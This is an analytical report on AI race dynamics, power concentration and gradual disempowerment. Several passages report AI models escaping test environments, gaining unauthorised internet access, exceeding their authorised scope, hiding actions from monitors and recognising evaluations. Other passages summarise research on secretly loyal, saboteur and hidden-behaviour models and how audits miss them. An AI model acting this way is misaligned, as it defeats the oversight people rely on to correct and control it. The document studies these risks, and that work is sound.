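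*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

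Firms race when the danger is low and slow down when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The two-firm example gives a similar result if a catastrophe makes each firm lose more than the prize. Once that extra loss reaches 3.6 times the prize, a firm with a careful rival does best to test fully. But two firms that are already cutting tests will keep doing so until it reaches about 16 times the prize, because being careful when a rival is reckless only lowers the total risk from 10% to 8.4%.

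What the firms count as high danger may also alarm everyone else. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, but by only 10% if they kept pace with safety, which advances at half the racing speed. In the model, racing together would then be more profitable than pacing together unless the chance of disaster exceeded about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. They note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to hold back.

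*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the winner gains so much that players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Whether fear of disaster restrains a race therefore depends on what the model assumes about the prize and about how much each player can affect the danger. Nobody has measured either for AI.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that it is safest if nobody knows anyone's capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. These findings seem to conflict mainly because the first paper models teams that choose once, while the second models firms that keep choosing. If a team chooses only once, all it can do with information about a close rival is cut safety further. Repeated choices also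 let firms use that information to detect and respond to a rival that abandons the slower pace. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before others respond.

The repeated version is probably more realistic for AI developers, because they release one model after another. It supports reporting on models that companies use internally, which tests before public release can miss. This gap had become a practical concern by late 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models have become too dangerous to release.

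### What companies promised and what they did

The best evidence that competition weakens safety commitments comes from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

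The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause with a similar effect. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

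Both provisions can be defended. In the two-firm example, a firm that keeps testing against a reckless rival gives up more than half its expected payoff and makes the world only slightly safer. A promise to be careful as long as others are careful might encourage restraint, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. The two documents show that competition affected what companies promised, but neither is evidence that a company shortened a test or ignored a result.

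The companies' conduct later in 2026 is evidence against the claim that competition undermines testing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October.

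OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because it had at least one close rival. In September, Alberto Romero wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together dominated the frontier. The August pause also came before the industry's public calls for a slowdown, so OpenAI could not assume others would join it.

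The pauses are still weaker evidence for testing than they appear. Both followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their confines, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had already affected another company. A developer may stop after a public embarrassment and still overlook a worrying score that nobody outside the company has seen. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI released Astra in early September. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because a test result stopped a planned release. But it is one case, known from press reports, and OpenAI already had Astra on the market.

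Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time.

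The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a company that has just raised that much can wait six weeks more easily than one that still needs the money.

Even careful internal testing may miss weaknesses that outsiders find. In October, METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had investigated the Hugging Face incident, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

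So far, competition has visibly weakened companies' promises, though their record in practice is mixed. There is at least one good example of a test stopping a release under competitive pressure, but too few to say how often that happens.

### Companies that ask to be bound

In his September essay calling for "pacing the frontier", Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

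Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check the training process as well as finished AI models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek wider agreement, including with China. In terms of the models of competition, the embedded evaluators would shorten how long a company can hide what it is doing.

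Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

The two-firm example predicts such appeals. Firms that would both cut testing if left alone would rather face a rule that binds them both, because they expect 49 with the rule and 45 without it. But large firms that wanted to keep out competitors would make the same request. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Ya Libnan reports. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. In *How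 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) object to the part of the plan that depends on coordination, and call the big developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse.

Exempting small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's earlier policy framework did this with thresholds for revenue and research spending. But small models carry risks too, especially open-weight ones. The antitrust worry is harder to resolve, because an agreement between competitors to slow down can protect both the public and their profits. A government could set a pace that companies must follow, so that they don't have to negotiate it among themselves.

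The companies moved in that direction on 30 November. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for US legislation. According to Ya Libnan and UA.News, these include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block a release. Companies would have to assess a model before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

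The waiting period is the measure that most directly addresses competition between developers. A fixed delay gives evaluators the same amount of time no matter how close the nearest rival is, and a company gains nothing by finishing its tests early. The delay would also apply to internal use, which could otherwise let a developer build a hidden lead.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

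None of this was binding. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Ya Libnan reports that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Romero reports that Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as the main obstacles. A US law could still bind both leading developers. Whether that would be enough depends on how far developers outside the law's reach lag behind them.

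### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of when testing began and ended for every major release, what the tests found, how long the release was delayed, and how close the nearest rival was. If worrying results delay releases just as long when a rival is weeks behind as when it is a year behind, competition does little damage to testing. If delays shrink when rivals are closer, or companies start testing later and finish sooner, the critics are right that competition undermines testing.

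Public announcements can't supply this record, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause but little reason to mention an evaluation it dropped to meet a deadline. Embedded evaluators could keep a fuller record if they can publish it without the company's permission. Researchers would also have to allow for differences between models, since a more dangerous model should take longer to test in any case.

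Some smaller tests will come sooner. Anthropic has said what it will do if its security falls short in January, and a rival may have started training a stronger model by then. OpenAI will have to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra or a successor, and it can say whether the fault that stopped the first release is gone. It would also be informative if OpenAI invoked its clause about less careful rivals, or if Anthropic paused without a significant lead even though its policy no longer requires it.

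## How much of power concentration can a test detect?

The winner of a race between developers may gain power as well as customers. If its models can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controls those models needs far fewer people's cooperation to carry out a decision. A test can show whether a model could do that work and whose orders it follows, but not who controls it or whether anyone else has a model as good.

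### Power that depends on other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, civil servants to run the ministries, and a large workforce to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, strike or talk to a journalist. Company owners face a milder version of this limit, because their engineers can object or resign.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check. Once AI can do these jobs, a leader can give them to systems that won't refuse instead of people who might. The leader with the most capable systems gains the most, because opponents have nothing comparable to resist with.

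The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose it needs 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten officials, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officials influence each other, and a ruler can often manage without the few who refuse, so the exact figures mean little. But replacing 90 officials with 90 copies of one model removes 90 separate decisions and adds roughly one, since the copies will tend to behave alike.

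Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, and a test can do something different about each:

| Risk factor | What a model-level test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders | Whether the model obeys plainly unlawful orders | Who gives the orders, and what a series of lawful orders adds up to |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Sometimes, signs that the model favours somebody | Whether a clean result means that there is no loyalty |
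| Exclusive access to powerful AI | How capable the model is | Who else has a model as good |

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The loyalty may be narrow, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action, or the model may judge for itself when and how to help that actor. Either way, the loyalty is a property of the model, so a good enough test could in principle find it.

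Auditors can already catch a model that does not hide its misbehavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

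Detection is much harder when a model conceals its behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to confess. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, but success averaged only 22% on the hardest group of models. These figures cover all 14 behaviours, many of them unrelated to loyalty. A real auditor would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

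The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The paper studied small open models that behaved normally in most conversations but encouraged users with certain extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician. Auditors could question the models but not inspect their inner workings. When the auditors didn't know whom a model served, five standard techniques found nothing, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. Automated audits could not reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

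Auditors did better when they knew the politician's name. Direct questions then exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, but in at most 3% on models whose training data contained a smaller share of harmful examples. Lamerton and Roger call detection low overall, but these are rates per attempt, and an auditor can ask many times. Fairly few people could plant a loyalty in a frontier model, so an auditor could also try the names of the developer's executives and the relevant officials one by one. Recognising a real loyalty would be difficult, because even a model that had not been trained to be loyal often gave answers that looked loyal when auditors described the whole loyalty in their prompts.

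Having another AI model read samples of the training data worked better. The model picked out the harmful examples even when they were a small fraction of the total, although it became less precise as that fraction fell. This is encouraging if an outsider slipped the examples into the data, but a senior executive who did so might also decide which data the auditors see. The auditors would then need their own right of access to the company's records.

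How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on how common hidden loyalties are and how often audits catch them. Suppose 5% of the models in some sensitive use have a hidden loyalty, and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit catches 58% of loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 2%. If it catches 22%, the chance falls only to about 4%, and if it catches none, the chance stays at 5%. Nobody knows what share of models really have hidden loyalties, or which of these detection rates best fits a frontier model.

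An audit can miss serious problems that nobody planted or deliberately trained a model to hide. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, which did not concern loyalty to a person, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

### The perfectly obedient model

Suppose the audits work perfectly, and a government led by a fairly elected president buys a model. The model doesn't help criminals with weapons, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and has no hidden loyalty. It does exactly what the president, its lawful owner, asks.

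In the first year, the president has the model take over routine work in the tax office, the police and the ministries, which stop replacing staff who leave. This is legal, and probably popular because it saves money. In the second year, the president asks for a ranking of organisations by their potential to cause disorder, a list of overdue tax returns that includes those of opposition donors, and draft regulations for an emergency. Each request has a legitimate use. An official who saw all three might have questioned their purpose, but the few officials who remain each see only one.

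In the third year, a court rules that the president must leave office after a disputed election, and the president orders the ministries to carry on. Thousands of officials would once have had to choose between the court and the president, but the model now does most of their work and follows the president's orders.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. In this case, no test failed, and the good results made the model more useful to the president. A less reliable model would have needed more staff to correct its mistakes, and weaker safeguards might have let opponents interfere with it.

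The obvious remedy is a model that refuses unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups. Evaluators can test for refusal by ordering a model to falsify a vote count or track judges, varying the wording and the supposed authority behind the order, and counting the refusals. Such a test would be valuable because if every copy of the model refuses, the effect is like a whole ministry refusing at once.

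Still, a high refusal rate might not be enough. If a model refuses 95% of the time and the president's staff can rephrase the order 100 times, the chance that it complies at least once is about 99.4%, assuming the attempts are independent. A human official would remember the earlier attempts and might warn somebody. Evaluators would therefore have to test the system around the model, to see whether it records such orders where the president cannot erase them.

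The second-year requests are harder because each is lawful. A model that saw them together might notice a pattern, but the president can divide the work among separate copies. The law may also be unclear in the cases that matter most, such as when two courts disagree during an emergency. A government that holds the model's trained parameters can also retrain it after the evaluation.

However, voters expect officials to carry out lawful policies even when the officials dislike them. If a developer trains a model to decide for itself which government orders are legitimate, the developer gains some power over an elected government. A narrow rule against plainly unlawful orders reduces this problem but covers fewer of the second-year requests.

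AISI describes tests for misalignment as still nascent, and says that working out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. Models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). A model that refuses to take part in a simulated coup might do so because it recognises the test.

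### Exclusive access before release

A company has sole access to its best model between the end of training and release, and may use it heavily in that time. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

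People see very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agent activity, or roughly 100,000 a week. Staff read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all the records.

Pistillo and colleagues worry about people losing control of AI, and they do not discuss coups. For them it is somewhat reassuring that senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. This is less reassuring for power concentration, because if agents do the work and other agents check it, a handful of executives make the decisions while fewer and fewer employees know enough to object. That would matter less if many employees still had to approve a dangerous use, but a test of the model can't establish whether they do.

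Outsiders also have trouble tracking how companies use AI internally, because companies disclose this voluntarily and sporadically, each with its own measures. One company counts agents running at once and the other compares workdays, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### The economic route

A small group can also gain power lawfully by owning what everyone else needs. AI could contribute to this by shifting income from workers to owners of capital. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 units of a country's income and owners receive 40. If AI takes over half the paid work at almost no cost, while total income stays the same and owners keep the savings, workers receive 30 and owners 70. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes this shift and adds that ownership of capital is already quite unequal. He also notes that the shift might not happen, because higher productivity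 could raise demand for the work AI can't do, and new kinds of jobs could appear, as IT support did after the computer.

Computing power also contributes to the concentration of power. A company with more revenue can buy more computing power, use it to build better models and earn still more revenue. AI that helps with research could strengthen this cycle. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that, once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

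Few companies and countries can compete at the frontier of AI. Romero describes OpenAI and Anthropic as dominant, and Bales found that the development of advanced models was concentrated in a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, though his data are from 2024. This concentration would be dangerous if any of these actors could escape the control of courts, customers or governments, but this evidence doesn't show that they can.

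Revenue and market share can also be misleading measures of a company's power. A company that sells little might keep its strongest model for internal use, and one that sells a lot might have customers who could easily switch. The share of computing power a company controls, and how much of it goes to internal work, would be better measures of its potential power. An evaluator would not learn any of this from examining the company's model.

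Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the general case that power could become extremely concentrated without a rogue AI. He assumes that AI never pursues its goals without limit, that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no single actor dominates at first. In his scenario, a polycrisis, several harms make each other worse. A few people, companies and countries get most of AI's benefits, while autonomous weapons and surveillance strengthen autocrats and disinformation makes it harder for institutions to respond. Those with the best AI then use it to gain more power.

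Bales aims to show only that this is plausible enough to study. He does not estimate its probability, and he deliberately leaves out most ways AI could make things better. Still, his argument shows that finding every misaligned model would not be enough to prevent extreme power concentration. He adds that concentration could make an AI takeover easier, since powerful people might already have given their systems a great deal of authority.

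### Whether power would spread anyway

The most hopeful objection is that competition and open models will keep power dispersed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so any advantage might be brief.

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Pistillo and colleagues say capabilities are doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival three months behind has about 60% of the leader's measured capability. If the lag stays the same, so does the percentage, but the absolute gap doubles every four months. A rival with 60% may still be able to defend itself, in which case open models are a real protection, but they protect much less if a small advantage is decisive, for example in finding a security flaw first. The estimate of a few months also compares only public models, so it leaves out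 any lead that a company keeps to itself.

A group that has a copy of a model still needs computers to run it. An opposition party with an open model and ten rented machines would not match a government running a hundred thousand copies. Open release spreads knowledge and small-scale uses more than it equalises the amount of work each side can do.

Existing law and elections may also continue to limit power. Courts can overrule a president, legislatures can control budgets, and no government has yet replaced most of its officials with AI. This is a good reason to think the danger is not immediate. But a court judgment has an effect only if people carry it out, so this protection depends partly on human cooperation, which AI could replace. Institutions may also respond poorly if AI weakens them first. Bales suggests that rich people could protect themselves from many of the resulting harms,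 and so have less reason to use their influence to prevent those harms.

Wide access to capable AI also has dangers, because more people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Responding to repeated attacks could exhaust a government's capacity. The attacks could also give a leader a popular reason to claim emergency powers, so widening access to disperse power could end up concentrating it.

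These dangers make unrestricted release a poor general answer to exclusive access, but there are options between the two. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check each other. For example, a legislature and a court could have systems as good as the president's without criminals having them too. This would help only if the institutions were independent and had enough computing power, and a test of the shared model would not show whether either condition was met.

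### Signs of a growing or shrinking risk

A useful first measure is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one that outsiders can use. The risk is growing if the gap widens or companies keep their strongest models private for longer, and shrinking if independent institutions get comparable models at about the same time. Measuring the gap requires running the same capability tests on both models.

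A second measure is how many people can still refuse an order. Governments could report the share of police, military and tax agency work that AI does, and how many people must approve a sensitive order. A company could report how many employees can change a model's instructions or training, and whether one executive can do so alone. If AI takes over more of the work but orders still need approval from several independent people, the risk may not grow much.

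Some measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose for other reasons would help, since they concern how far companies have handed review and decisions to AI. If every large developer regularly reported its computing power and revenue in the same way, the figures would show whether the economic lead is lasting. It is a better sign if a different company takes the lead every few months than if one company keeps extending its lead.

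The danger from hidden loyalties and openly abusive orders would also be much smaller if auditors could reliably find loyalties that a separate team had planted in frontier models, without knowing whom the models served, and if models kept refusing unlawful orders after hundreds of attempts. But a model that passed both tests would still obey the president whose requests are all lawful.

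## Can gradual disempowerment be measured in time?

The president in the last example wanted more power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because all three need people's work, attention and consent, and AI will weaken that need. The loss would come from many ordinary decisions to use AI, and it could become permanent even if no AI system seeks power.

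### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence because every economy and government so far has needed human labour and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do the same work for less, a firm that keeps its workers may lose business to one that replaces them. Minimum-wage and safety laws also add to the cost of employing people, while employers face few equivalent costs for AI.

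As wages shrink, people spend less and so have less influence over what gets produced. Growth could still leave them richer than they are today, through share ownership or state payments, while their portion of economic power falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

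Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI can now write and recommend content, and increasingly reads it too, so an idea could spread without doing people any good. An early example is Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, slip into Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can survive partly because models reproduce it easily.

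Besides soldiers and officials, governments need taxes, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced to. These needs gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. States that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can come to depend less on its people. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most rich countries would likewise start the transition to AI with working elections.

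Companies that automate can use their profits to weaken the systems that might otherwise correct them. If voters want to tax these companies, for example, the companies can lobby against the tax and try to persuade the public that it benefits from automation. If they succeed, they automate more and have more to spend. The tobacco industry spent money on both lobbying and public persuasion for decades.

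A remedy can solve a problem in one area and still create it in another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their income at the same time that it stops depending on them.

### A worked example on public revenue

Taxes make this change in dependence easier to see. Suppose workers earn 60 of a country's total income of 100, as in the United States, and owners of capital earn the other 40. If we assume the government takes 30% of wages and 20% of capital income, it raises 18 from workers and 8 from owners.

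Now suppose half the wage bill moves to AI, and its owners collect that income. Revenue falls to 23. To get back to 26, the government raises its tax on capital income from 20% to about 24%. Alternatively, suppose nobody's wages fall, but AI creates an extra 100 of income for owners.

| | Before | Half the wage bill moves to AI | AI adds income and wages stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
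| Capital income | 40 | 70 | 140 |
| Public revenue | 26 | 26 | 46 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 35% | 39% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The last row shows how much the government gains when its workers do well. A school programme that costs 1.5 a year and raises wages by 10% pays for itself at first, but loses money after half the wage bill has moved to AI. A government that cares about its citizens might still fund the programme, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

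In the third column, workers' share of revenue falls almost as far, yet the programme still pays for itself. A falling share is therefore not enough to show whether the programme pays for itself. Economists would also need to estimate how much revenue the government gains when workers become more productive.

The example leaves out sales taxes and workers who own shares. Those workers would keep some income, but the government could tax it whether or not they worked.

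### How every release can pass

Suppose that 50 AI models come out one after another, and each automates 2% of the paid work that people still do. After the 50th release, people do about 36% of the work they started with. That last release looks the least harmful, because it automates only about 0.7% of the original work.

Each of these models could pass a dangerous capability evaluation, which does not cover ordinary work. An evaluator could measure that too, but a 2% change would be a poor reason to block a useful product. Kulveit and colleagues note that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its users ask.

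The first users may not notice a problem. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI traders beat its human competitors. The firm succeeds, so its rivals adopt AI too. The problem might become visible only later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

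Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem in rivers. Under the US Clean Water Act, states calculate how much of a pollutant a polluted river can take each day and still meet water quality standards. They divide that total among the sources. Suppose a river can take 60 kilograms a day and 100 factories each release one kilogram. An inspector checking one factory would find its discharge harmless, but together the factories have to cut their discharges by 40%.

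A cumulative limit would be much harder to set for AI than for river pollution. Chemists can measure a pollutant in the water and trace it to particular pipes. There is no agreed unit for human influence, nobody knows how much of it a society can safely lose, and a model's effect depends on how thousands of organisations use it. Some uses also increase people's influence, such as an assistant that helps a tenant write a legal appeal. The river comparison supports measuring AI's total effect on human influence but doesn't show how to do it.

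### What studies of users measure

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI assistants weaken individual users' control over their own lives. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, built a model-level test with 3,000 simulated user queries and ran it on 25 models. It scores six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
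- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

In one query, a statistics student asks for help working out an answer without being given it, and a model that gives the full solution loses seven of ten points. In another set, the user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and the model loses points if it steers the user towards the money.

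The models generally gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from simply maximising the score, because people disagree about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may want an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the other two researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

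Researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions that depend on their values. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of the ratings they checked were within one level of human ratings.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Each day, a service with 100 million conversations would have about 76,000 such cases. The researchers found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many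 users never return to say what happened.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

A separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The models may have changed, or different people may have left ratings, or those people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Developers that train models on user approval may therefore reinforce behaviour that harms users.

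Both studies are useful evidence about how assistants treat people, but they cover very little of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. *HumanAgencyBench* tests a model's replies, while *Who's in Charge?* monitors one company's product and doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Neither measures whether employers still need workers or governments still need taxpayers. In *Who's in Charge?*, software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations and looked the safest, yet it may be where AI replaces the most paid work.

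Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that someone can understand their situation and act on their own values, yet still live in a world that doesn't give them what they want. A worker whose AI assistant honestly explains that her job is about to disappear would not count as disempowered in their data. They do suggest one connection to the larger argument. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If those teams win business even when their work departs from their members' values, valuable work could drift away from what people want, though neither study tested this.

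### Would people keep control anyway?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post that describes itself as rough notes, accepts that AI could end human wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power. The owners of AI systems would receive all the income from unpaid AI work, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. Rich owners would still decide which culture to pay for, and the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers how to stay in control. The post guesses that, if AI systems do what people want, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

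This would be little comfort to someone who lives on wages. The post agrees that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens and that wealth would become highly concentrated. It mainly disputes that the people at the top would also lose control.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to protect even the owners. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with wealth and political power but lost ground to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money.

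The monarchy is an awkward example for the thesis, though, because as English kings lost their power, people noticed who held it and fought over it. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. His criticism centres on resistance, because people who expect to lose from AI may organise against it long before the most advanced systems exist. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, and some may change course.

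Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. He also thinks AI could provoke serious social conflict, which might speed up automation if governments turned to AI for security.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance too, but think competition would defeat much of it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. Their argument would be weaker if several competing countries adopted limits and kept them for years without much economic harm.

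*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an honest, capable assistant could help them get more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since their suggested remedies include AI delegates that argue for people's interests. A good delegate could help a citizen understand a bill and respond to it. But it would not give her bargaining power if the government no longer needed her taxes or cooperation. The company or agency on the other side would also have AI working for it.

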